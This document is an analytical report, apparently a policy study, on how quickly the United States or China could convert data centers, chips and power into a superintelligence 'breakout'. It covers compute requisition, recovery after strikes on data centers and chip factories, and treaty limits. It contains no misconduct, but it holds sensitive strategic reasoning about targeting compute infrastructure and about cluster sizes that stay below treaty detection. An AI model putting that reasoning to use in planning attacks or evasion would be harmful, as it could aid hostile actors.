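China's government has broader formal powers and faces little risk of losing in court. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, once the state orders a general or partial mobilization, the authorities can requisition civilian facilities and equipment. Owners must comply and are entitled to compensation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations to support intelligence work.

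Beijing might not need either law. The Communist Party has committees inside the large technology companies, and a state-backed investor took a one percent stake and a board seat in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021. State-owned telephone companies run many large data centers. In 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and the company did not fight them in court.

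China could therefore probably enforce the decision sooner than the United States, but it has much less computing capacity to convert. In May 2025, only about a quarter of advanced clusters were outside the United States, and that quarter was split among China and all other countries. China also has a mix of Huawei chips and several generations of Nvidia chips, which makes pooling harder.

### Clearing the machines and bringing in the models

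An operator can stop a customer's job within minutes. Deciding whose job to stop takes longer, because hospitals, banks and the armed forces also use rented AI chips, and a government that cut them off carelessly would damage its own country. It would probably cut off image generators, free chatbots and advertising first. Taking 90 percent of national compute, as the example below assumes, would require cutting off much more than these.

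The DPA makes contracts a smaller obstacle by protecting a company from damages when complying with an order means breaking other commitments. Haynes Boone points out that this protection continues even when the rest of the act has lapsed. Foreign customers could still sue in their own courts.

Moving a model to another data center is physically easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in 80 seconds. Getting it to run well there is harder, because each lab has its own training code and internal tools, which engineers tune to particular chips. Each additional site also gives rivals another place to steal the weights. If several labs joined the project, they would need to settle on one lab's model to build on, and the other teams might spend months learning its system.

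The government cannot requisition researchers because the U.S. Code excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so they would have to join willingly. The Defense Production Act lets the government make voluntary agreements with industry and keep a pool of executives who have volunteered for public service, which might help with coordination. Neither provision would increase the number of people who know how to run a frontier project, and strict security clearances would exclude some of them.

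### Why a poor training site can still do research

Ordinary training slows down when the chips are far apart, because after each step every group of chips has to share its proposed weight changes with all the others. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, that means sending two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds on a 100-gigabit link. Over a hundred thousand steps, communication alone would take about six months. Links a hundred times as fast would reduce this to under two days, and some companies have laid very fast fiber between their largest sites. Researchers have also developed methods that exchange updates much less often. One of them, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, communicated 500 times less in its original 2023 test. But scattered inference sites with ordinary connections would still be poorly suited to one giant training run.

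Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, requires much less data to move between sites. Suppose the model's attempt at a task is 100,000 tokens long, with eight bytes per token to store the token and the probability the model gave it. The attempt would be less than a megabyte, and the same 100-gigabit link could carry about 15,000 of them a second. A distant site could generate attempts all day, send them to a central training cluster and download new weights every hour, which would take 80 seconds each time. The site's copies of the model would always be slightly out of date, which would make their attempts somewhat less useful for training. The project would also need at least one tightly connected cluster to update the weights.

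AI research agents need even less from the network, because they mostly exchange text and code. Many of their experiments are small enough to run within one site. So most inference capacity that is poorly suited to a giant training run would still be valuable to a breakout, if the country already has a model good enough to do research.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate, based on chip sales and Epoch's own index of inference performance, covers how much agent work the chips could do, not how much good research that work would produce. Still, a rival that counted only FLOP would have missed much of the increase in the work that converted data centers could do.

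If three-quarters of January's 15 million H100-equivalents were in the United States and the government converted nine-tenths of those, the project would have roughly ten million. In the hypothetical data center described earlier, 100,000 chips of that speed ran 20,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. At that ratio, ten million would run about two million copies, leaving no chips for the copies' experiments.

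### Which hardware converts easily

Large, recent clusters with fast internal networks are the most useful to convert, since they can train models, run experiments or host agents. Recent inference servers are nearly as good for hosting agents and for reinforcement learning. Memory often limits the older servers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the terabyte model needs at least thirteen closely linked H100s.

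Agents make this worse because a model keeps a running record of everything it has read and written in a session, and an agent's session can be very long. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes how these records fill the chips' fast memory and force operators to move some data to slower storage. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now rates hardware by how many agents it can run at once per megawatt, at speeds users would accept. A government planning a conversion would learn more from that number than from a count of chips.

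Mixing chip types is most of a problem in a single giant run, where the slowest chips slow down the rest. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the remainder. Software written for one make can run badly on another or not run at all. But each group of agents can run on one type of chip, and some software has already been adapted. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from all three companies.

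### How much a leading lab would gain

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the leading lab holds 25 percent of national compute and uses 63 percent of that for research, with the rest going to customers. Its research then gets 0.25 × 0.63, or about 16 percent, of the national total. If the government gives 90 percent of national compute to the lab's research, the increase is

0.90 / (0.25 × 0.63) ≈ 5.7

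If research speed grows with the square root of compute, 5.7 times as much compute would make research about 2.4 times as fast. A year's work would then take about five months.

The lab could drop its own customers without any help from the government, which would multiply its research compute by about 1.6. Getting everyone else's chips would multiply it by another 3.6. The table shows the increase under different assumptions.

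| Illustrative case | Research compute | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lab drops its own customers, no takeover | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Lab gets 50% of national compute | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| Lab gets 90% | 5.7× | 2.4× |
| Lab gets 90%, but outside chips are half as useful | 3.7× | 1.9× |
| Lab gets 90%, having started with 50% | 2.9× | 1.7× |

Even if mixed chips and slow links halved the value of every chip from outside the lab, research would still go almost twice as fast. The last row suggests that conversion adds less in a country where one company already has much of the compute.

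The square root is the weakest assumption. One way to justify it is to assume that research depends equally on compute and on researchers, and that the number of researchers stays fixed. The square root then already accounts for scarce staff, which is why 5.7 times the compute gives less than 5.7 times the speed. If the new chips can run AI researchers as good as the human ones, the number of researchers also rises and the square root is too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, because millions of agents may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same few large experiments. An exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5 gives a speedup of only 1.7, while 0.7 gives 3.4.

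### Money and company resistance

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A project four times as large would cost about $160 billion a year at the same prices, roughly a quarter of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect the biggest American technology companies to spend on compute clusters in 2026. The United States could afford it, but not out of the DPA's existing budget. The Pentagon asked for about $30 billion in DPA funds for fiscal 2027, largely for chemicals, minerals and munitions. The act also normally requires Congress to approve large purchases, although President Trump waived that requirement for medical supplies during the pandemic emergency.

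Paying companies for their chips would not replace the revenue they earn by selling services on them, and customers who lost access might move to foreign suppliers permanently. These losses are a strong reason not to convert data centers for a vague or temporary purpose, but they would matter much less to a government that believed superintelligence was a year away.

Not all companies would resist, because the lab chosen to lead would receive its competitors' machines. The competitors would lose their business, so the strongest opposition would probably come from firms that own a lot of compute but have no leading model. Rozenshtein expects that a company fighting a DPA order would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order, which the court can do within days.

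Threats are less reliable than orders. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, and that Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its tools. A government attempting a breakout could not respond that way to the lab whose model it needed. It would also need that lab's engineers to work hard, which a court order cannot make them do.

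A government could do much of this work in advance. It could sign cloud contracts that allow for a sudden large order, get security clearances for key staff, and pay companies to keep a leading model working on several kinds of chip. Each step has an ordinary justification, such as preparing for a cyberattack, and together they could cut the conversion from months to weeks.

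## Chip factories and the replacement of lost compute

Conversion can only use chips that a country already has, while factories supply new ones. New production matters little on the first day of a breakout, but it determines how much compute the country will have a year later and how soon it can resume if a rival destroys its data centers. Iran's breakout time likewise depended both on how many centrifuges it was running and on how fast it could install more.

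### From blank wafer to finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but leave most of the manufacturing to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's factories print circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that each yield dozens of AI processors. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory chips that sit next to the processor. An Nvidia H100 has six of these stacks, although most versions use only five, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

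Packaging then joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, puts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two for a modern AI chip.

In the *Methodology* for the same data, Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer leaves the factory about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about two weeks later. Making an advanced wafer usually takes three months or more, so a chip started today would go on sale in about six months.

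Building a new wafer factory takes years. TSMC began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Packaging can expand faster. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but by the end of 2025 it was probably memory. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a projection that the gap between packaging supply and demand would shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026, and argues that memory has become the limit.

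A government that wanted more AI chips quickly could divert much capacity from other products at only one of these stages, the production of advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, computers and other products. The government could order factories to make AI processors instead of phone processors, much as it could order data centers to drop their customers. Without more packaging and memory, however, the extra processors would remain unfinished.

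### How long a breakout has to last before factories matter

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute factories add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold rate had always held, the total stock would also grow 2.5-fold a year. The table shows what this growth would add during breakouts of different lengths, again assuming that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

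| Length of breakout | Stock at the end, compared with the start | Research speed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.08× | 1.04× |
| 3 months | 1.26× | 1.12× |
| 6 months | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| 1 year | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| 2 years | 6.3× | 2.5× |

New chips would hardly matter in a breakout lasting weeks, and any that arrived would have been ordered long before. In the illustrative conversion described earlier, the leading lab's research compute rose almost at once to 5.7 times its earlier level. Ordinary growth would take about 23 months to produce the same increase for a lab with a constant share of the national total.

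Chip inventories could help a little in a short attempt. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, mostly meant for Chinese customers it could not yet sell to. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stock equaled almost 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the time. A government could seize such a stock much faster than it could make that many chips.

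Over two years, the chips that arrive after the breakout begins matter more than the original stock, because they would make up more than four-fifths of the chips running at the end. A country that imports its chips might not receive them. If its suppliers cut it off while everyone else kept growing at the same rate, after one year it would have 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16 percent. A domestic factory gives some protection, provided it can also get memory, packaging, and spare parts for its machines.

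A chip factory announced today would contribute nothing to a breakout in the next two or three years. Over a longer period it adds to the country's latent capacity, whether or not the government that subsidized it had superintelligence in mind.

### American and Chinese production

The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but other countries make most of the new ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that nearly all leading AI chips still pass through TSMC, mainly in Taiwan. Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

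TSMC is investing heavily in Arizona. Its first plant there uses a process from the same family as the one used for Nvidia's B200 and B300, so it can make processors for very capable AI chips. But TSMC's plants in Taiwan remain two major generations ahead. They already make 3-nanometer chips in large numbers, and they started volume production of the next generation, 2-nanometer, in late 2025. Processors made in Arizona also still need packaging and memory from elsewhere.

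China makes fewer and less advanced chips, but it depends less on foreign factories. Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. American and allied export controls deny that chain the best lithography machines and much of the memory it needs.

These differences expose the two countries to different kinds of attack. If missiles hit data centers in Virginia or Texas, new chips would keep arriving from the factories in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of that supply without a strike on American soil, though American data centers would keep running. To stop Huawei's production by force, an attacker would have to strike mainland China.

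After an attack by China, the United States would also have trouble rebuilding with Chinese parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that some components could carry "CCP trojan horses" into important American data centers, giving the Chinese Communist Party hidden ways to spy on or disable them.

### Replacing a destroyed stock

When compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with 100 units today had 40 a year ago, so 60 percent of its stock is less than a year old. An attacker who destroys the country's data centers therefore mostly destroys the past year's production, and the factories will make more than that in the coming year.

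Suppose a country loses 90 percent of its compute but keeps its whole supply of new chips. If its original stock was 1, it has 0.1 left, and after *t* years the factories have added 2.5*ᵗ* − 1. It regains the old level when

0.1 + (2.5*ᵗ* − 1) = 1

so 2.5*ᵗ* = 1.9, and *t* is about 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. Losing the last 10 percent as well would hardly change the answer. The country would then need nine months, which is simply the time the stock takes to double.

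It would still have less compute than it would have had without the attack, but the gap closes quickly. After eight months it has about half as much as it would have had. After two years it has 86 percent, which puts it only two months behind schedule. Under the square-root rule, a research project that would have taken a year takes about four months longer.

All this depends on what happens to the flow:

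| Supply of new chips after the attack | Time to regain the old stock |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 8 months |
| Stays at its level on the day of the attack | 12 months |
| Falls by half and stays there | 2 years |
| Falls by 90%, then grows 2.5-fold a year | 2½ years |
| Falls by 90% and stays there | almost 10 years |

The calculation applies a worldwide growth rate for chip sales to one country. It also assumes that the new chips would have buildings, cooling systems and power connections ready for them. An attack that destroyed the old chips would probably destroy these too, and they could take longer to replace. But the country would need fewer chips than it lost, because newer ones are faster. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the compute they provided doubled.

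### Simulated attacks on AI compute

A 2026 model extends this reasoning by estimating how much attacks on AI compute would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. It sets a target in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The model combines a forecast of each country's hardware with an estimate of how fast research on that hardware improves the software. It then removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

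The mildest scenario has two versions. In one, the attacker destroys between half and nine-tenths of the country's compute by hitting the largest data centers, and the delay is small because new chips soon replace those lost. In the other, the attacker spares the data centers and destroys the perhaps ten leading chip factories and packaging plants. The longest delay in this version is nearly ten times as long as in the first. An early attack prevents the country from getting most of the compute it would have used, but a late one has little effect because the country has already installed what it needs.

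In the middle scenario, the attacker hits data centers and factories together. The longest delay is not much greater than from hitting factories alone, but late attacks work better because a country that has just lost its stock of compute needs the factories to replace it. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker also destroys nine-tenths of the new compute every month, which causes much longer delays than a single round of strikes. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, and such a campaign would mean striking dozens of targets in a nuclear-armed country.

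In the model, the government can also respond by giving the leading lab nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, for research. This almost cancels the delay in the middle scenario. When the attacker hits only the supply chain, the lab can end up ahead of its original schedule, because it gains more from its competitors' machines than it loses in future chips.

This is possible in the earlier conversion example, where the lab's research started with about 16 percent of national compute. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the lab gets nine-tenths of what remains, its research has 9 percent of the original total, about 43 percent less than it started with. If the attack destroyed less than about 82 percent and the lab still got nine-tenths of the rest, its research would have more compute than before the attack.

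A country can gain more in this way if its compute was less concentrated to begin with. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives older estimates in which Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and China as a whole had about 15 percent. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. On these figures, DeepSeek had about 7 percent of China's compute. If China lost 90 percent of its compute and the government gave DeepSeek nine-tenths of the remainder, DeepSeek would have about 9 percent of China's original total, which is more than it started with.

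Commercial data centers that a country has not yet converted act as a reserve, which the government can use only once. If it had already converted them for a breakout before the attack, the lab would lose 90 percent of its compute along with everyone else, and few commercial machines would be left to take. An attack during a breakout could therefore do more damage to the project than the same attack beforehand.

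### Software progress and continued investment

The simulated delays are short in large part because of the assumptions that software keeps improving quickly on whatever hardware survives and that companies or governments keep paying for new data centers on the original schedule.

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automates its AI research, if the company went as fast as it could. At that pace, software progress would make up for losing 90 percent of the hardware, a tenfold loss, in about two months. But the research also needs hardware. Under the square-root rule, a tenth of the compute makes research about a third as fast, so recovery would take about six months. Replacement chips would also be arriving during that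 time.

The millionfold figure is only a guess, and the square-root rule may be too generous when so little compute is left. Some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones, and researchers find this out by running large experiments. If an attack destroyed every big cluster and left thousands of scattered servers, the lab might be unable to run those experiments even slowly. The simulation assumes that each software improvement works equally well at every scale, so it probably underestimates the delay from an attack that hits the largest sites first.

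The assumption about investment is even weaker. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building, even without an attack. After a missile strike on one billion-dollar data center, lenders and insurers would be reluctant to back another.

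A government that believed its rival was about to reach superintelligence would probably take over the spending. It would have to act quickly, because the factories book production months ahead and would give the capacity to other customers if American orders stopped. If half the orders disappeared and nobody replaced them, regaining the lost stock would take two years instead of eight months, even with every factory intact.

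## Electric power and grid connections as a limit

A new AI chip is useless until a data center can power it. In the United States, connecting a large new site to the grid can take longer than making its chips, so power affects how fast the country's latent capacity grows. Power is much less of an obstacle when a government converts existing data centers, because they are already connected.

### From megawatts to chips

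The largest AI data centers now need about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), roughly the output of a typical nuclear power plant. In September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of *IT power* (power capacity for computing hardware, excluding cooling). By November, the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

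OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, gives a rough conversion rate from megawatts to chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that by December 2025 it was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. If Colossus 2 used only chips like these, it could run

946,000 kilowatts / 2 kilowatts per chip = 473,000 chips

Each chip does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site would match about 1.2 million H100s, or 1,250 per megawatt. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of about 340,000 to 660,000 chips for this site. Cooling and other overhead could raise the site's peak demand to about 1,300 megawatts.

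Older chips do less computing with the same power, so a country can add compute without adding power by replacing them with new ones. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the first Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts in March 2025. Those chips were about as fast as an H100, so the site had only about 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

### How long power takes to arrive

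Electricity from a distant power plant passes through a transformer that raises its voltage, then along transmission lines, then through more transformers that lower the voltage for the data center. A shortage at any of these points can delay a site, even in a country that generates plenty of electricity.

New American power plants are slow to connect to the grid. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that in 2024 the typical project above 20 megawatts waited thirty months for approval of its connection request and another thirty-five to begin commercial operation. The United States has also been building transmission lines more slowly, averaging 700 new miles a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016.

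Data centers wait in a queue of their own while the utility checks whether the grid can carry the extra load and makes any upgrades needed. The table shows recent American waiting times. The transformer figure comes from a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), and the other figures come from Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

| What the data center needs | Typical wait |
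|---|---|
| Grid connection | 1–3 years, but up to 7 in northern Virginia |
| Large transformer | about 2½ years |
| Large gas turbine | 2–3 years or more |
| On-site power of any kind | usually 1–2 years |
| Fuel cells | 3–4 months |

The transformer shortage may get worse. Researchers at Johns Hopkins expect supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 and to become acutely short by 2030, according to Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that the same researchers found that data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap and that a trade disruption would raise the shortfall to 25 percent. Most large transformers in the United States are imported.

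Losing transformers could lengthen the recovery times in the previous section. A country that lost 90 percent of its compute in an attack could regain the old level in eight months if it had sites with enough power for the replacement chips. If the attack also destroyed the large transformers at its biggest sites, those sites might need more than two years. Utilities could not simply borrow replacements, because manufacturers build large transformers to order.

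Many companies avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. The first Colossus used about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. On-site power costs more, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think it will be difficult to supply the largest data centers this way. But Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to generate several gigawatts of their own power, off the grid.

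Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, are the quickest option but also among the most expensive. A government in the middle of a breakout would care little about the price and much more about how many units manufacturers could deliver. A normal order takes three months, but manufacturers might not be able to supply gigawatts that quickly.

### Growing the stock and converting it

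If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt improves by a quarter each year, the power needed doubles annually. The United States had roughly eleven million H100-equivalents in January 2026, which might have needed 12 gigawatts. Three doublings would bring that to 96 gigawatts in January 2029. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) puts planned data centers at 48.5 gigawatts in the area of PJM, a regional grid that serves more than 67 million people. That is about 30 percent of PJM's peak demand in the summer of 2025, and the national total of 96 gigawatts would equal about 60 percent. Growth at this pace would soon have to slow, rely on much more on-site power, or move abroad.

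Conversion can use the grid connections that data centers already have. In the earlier example, the government took about ten million H100-equivalents for one project. These would need between 8 and 15 gigawatts, depending on the age of the chips, and the existing connections cover all of it. The data centers might draw more power than before, since research can keep chips busy while customers are asleep. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assume that chips are in use 70 percent of the time on average. If power use rose in proportion, running them constantly would increase it by about 43 percent. The sites' own connections should be able to carry this, although the regional grid might have trouble supplying it on a hot afternoon.

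A very large training run is harder to power, because it works best at a single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by around the end of 2027. With GB200 chips, that run would need 2,000 megawatts, about twice what any site has now. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A breakout that depended on such a run might have to wait for Fairwater or for more efficient chips.

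The three largest existing sites, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have about 2,800 megawatts in total, which is enough for the run today. But they are hundreds of miles apart, and New Carlisle uses Amazon's chips while the other two use Nvidia's, so splitting the run across them would make it less efficient. The distance would matter much less for reinforcement learning and research agents. Power at a single site therefore limits one kind of training more than it limits a breakout as a whole.

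Training can also damage a site's power equipment, because thousands of chips start and stop together and demand can jump or collapse within seconds. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports cracked turbines, and batteries that operators had to replace within months or weeks. Operators can smooth the load with extra batteries or by having the chips do pointless calculations during pauses. A government that switched inference sites to large-scale training overnight might not have time to install the batteries. Research agents should cause smaller swings, because they do not all work in step.

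### American and Chinese power

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, compared how long it takes in ten countries for a 100-megawatt AI data center to go from project approval to first operation. They estimate 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure is the average of 18 months with on-site power and 30 with a grid connection. Reaching full capacity takes about another year in every country. The estimates outside the United States are based on fewer projects, and the Emirati estimate excludes delays from the war with Iran.

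If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it nearly quadruples in 18 months, so a German data center that opens 18 months after an American one with the same chips would start with about a quarter of the share of world compute. In the Carnegie model, opening a year late costs an American data center more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Companies already pay heavily for speed, so more money from a government might speed things up very little.

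China was not among the ten countries, but it is plainly in a different position. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, describe the difference with a formula. Put in terms of compute, it says

usable compute = compute per watt × min(*P*ₐ, *P*꜀)

where *P*ₐ is the power available to AI and *P*꜀ is the power the country's chips would draw at full load. The smaller of the two sets the limit. Suppose one country has 15 gigawatts available and chips that could use 20, while another has 20 gigawatts available and chips that could use only 5. Another gigawatt of power helps the first country and does nothing for the second. Dunnmon and colleagues think the United States resembles the first country and China the second.

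There is strong evidence that chip supply limits China more than power does. China generated almost two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy believe it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Its chips do less computing per watt, however. Huawei's data center in Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), compared with 1,250 for the GB200. Matching Colossus 2 at that efficiency would take about 2.5 gigawatts, which China could spare more easily than it could make the chips.

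### Federal money and local opposition

On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued five determinations on energy under the Defense Production Act. The one on grid equipment, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), covers transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers and the steel for transformer cores. It declares them essential to national defense and directs the Energy Department to support their production. It does not mention AI or data centers.

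As the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains, these determinations come under Title III of the act, which lets the government buy equipment, promise to buy it later or help pay for factories. The priority orders that a government might use to take over data centers come under Title I. Such an order could move one project to the front of the line for a transformer, but another customer would then wait longer. Title III can increase the total supply, but only once new factories are built.

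Congress has so far appropriated only $1 billion for energy projects under the act. One of the first, a four-year project described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026), will receive up to $50 million to improve existing power lines and add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity. If data centers got all of it, that could power roughly 120,000 GB200 chips and their cooling. Howland (2026), in *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding*, reports that the Energy Department expects a separate, much larger program to add 23 gigawatts of grid capacity. Both would increase the country's latent capacity over several years, too slowly to help much in a breakout that began tomorrow.

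Some states are moving in the other direction. Less than three months after the April determinations, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in New York so that residents would not have to pay for transmission lines built for demand that might never appear. The concern about bills has some basis. Sofi cites PJM's independent market monitor, which calculated that one $16.4 billion auction for future generating capacity would have cost about $6.5 billion less without existing and forecast data centers. Most of the difference came from the forecast data centers, which did not exist yet.

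Opponents elsewhere have also had some success. Dunnmon and colleagues cite a count of $18 billion in canceled American projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. A moratorium on new data centers leaves existing ones running. Local opposition can therefore slow the growth of latent capacity without affecting the government's ability to convert it.

### Whether power shortages are overstated

Warnings about power rely partly on inflated demand forecasts. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project before choosing a site, so forecasters can count it more than once. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy that developers drop two-thirds of data center power requests when they have to pay to keep them.

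The grid also has spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build it for the few hours of highest demand. Dunnmon and colleagues cite a Duke University estimate that the grid could supply nearly 100 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their power use slightly during about 200 hours a year. In theory, that would cover the three doublings calculated above. A national AI project could accept such interruptions more easily than a hospital's cloud provider, since most research agents can pause for an afternoon.

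Companies have also kept building. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, found that construction times had fallen by five months. Chip makers would have had trouble selling their chips if power had already been the main limit, but at the end of 2025 their problem was a shortage of memory.

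This is good evidence that power has so far delayed particular sites more than it has limited the national total, but it is weaker evidence about the next three years. SynMax's figure covers only projects that broke ground, which leaves out those still waiting for a connection. Flexible data centers would need fewer new power plants, but they would still need transformers and substations, and the 100 gigawatts of spare capacity is scattered around the country. Each doubling also adds as many gigawatts as all the previous ones combined, so an industry that secured 12 gigawatts without much trouble could still fail to secure another 48.

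### Spare electricity as latency

Superintelligence would require a lot of electricity, so spare generating capacity could count as part of a country's latency. On its own, spare capacity is like the uranium mine at the low end of the nuclear spectrum, since many countries have it and would still have most of the work left to do. Total generation is a poor measure of spare capacity. China generates far more electricity than the United States, but its factories and homes use most of it, leaving only the remainder for new data centers.

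A better test is whether the spare power would shorten the breakout time. It would do little to shorten China's today, because chips are the scarcer input. That could change quickly if China obtained a million chips as efficient as the GB200, whether through a change in export controls or from its own factories. The chips would need less than 3 gigawatts, including cooling. China approved nearly 100 gigawatts of coal plants in 2024, so generation would not be the problem. If China also had finished buildings with transformers and cooling, it might be running the chips within months. Otherwise it would first have to build the data centers, which takes about two years even in the United States.

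Power that already reaches an empty data center should therefore count as latency, and a surplus elsewhere on the grid should count for much less. Rivals can see both from satellites, but they would learn little about either by comparing national electricity output. The United States has the opposite gap, a shortage of connected power, so any chips it had in warehouses would add to its latency only as fast as it could connect them. In a breakout, it could shorten that wait by taking power from other large users, such as aluminum smelters, and putting the chips in temporary buildings next to those sites.

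## Estimating the breakout time

The easiest part of a breakout to estimate is a training run of known size. The calculation from the earlier example can be written as a formula:

training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about the speed of an H100), and runs them at 50 percent utilization. It would finish such a run in

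5 × 10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. Sixteen of the same chips would need about 1,980 years.

### Treaty limits based on training time

Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster a country could leave undeclared under a treaty drafted at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth the size of the largest runs of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

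Scher and colleagues used the training-time formula to choose the cluster size. They assume 50 percent utilization and eight-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Sixteen undeclared H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the 10²² limit in 7.3 days and the 10²⁴ limit in two years. A small secret project could therefore do a run that needed approval without getting it, but it would struggle to do a forbidden one.

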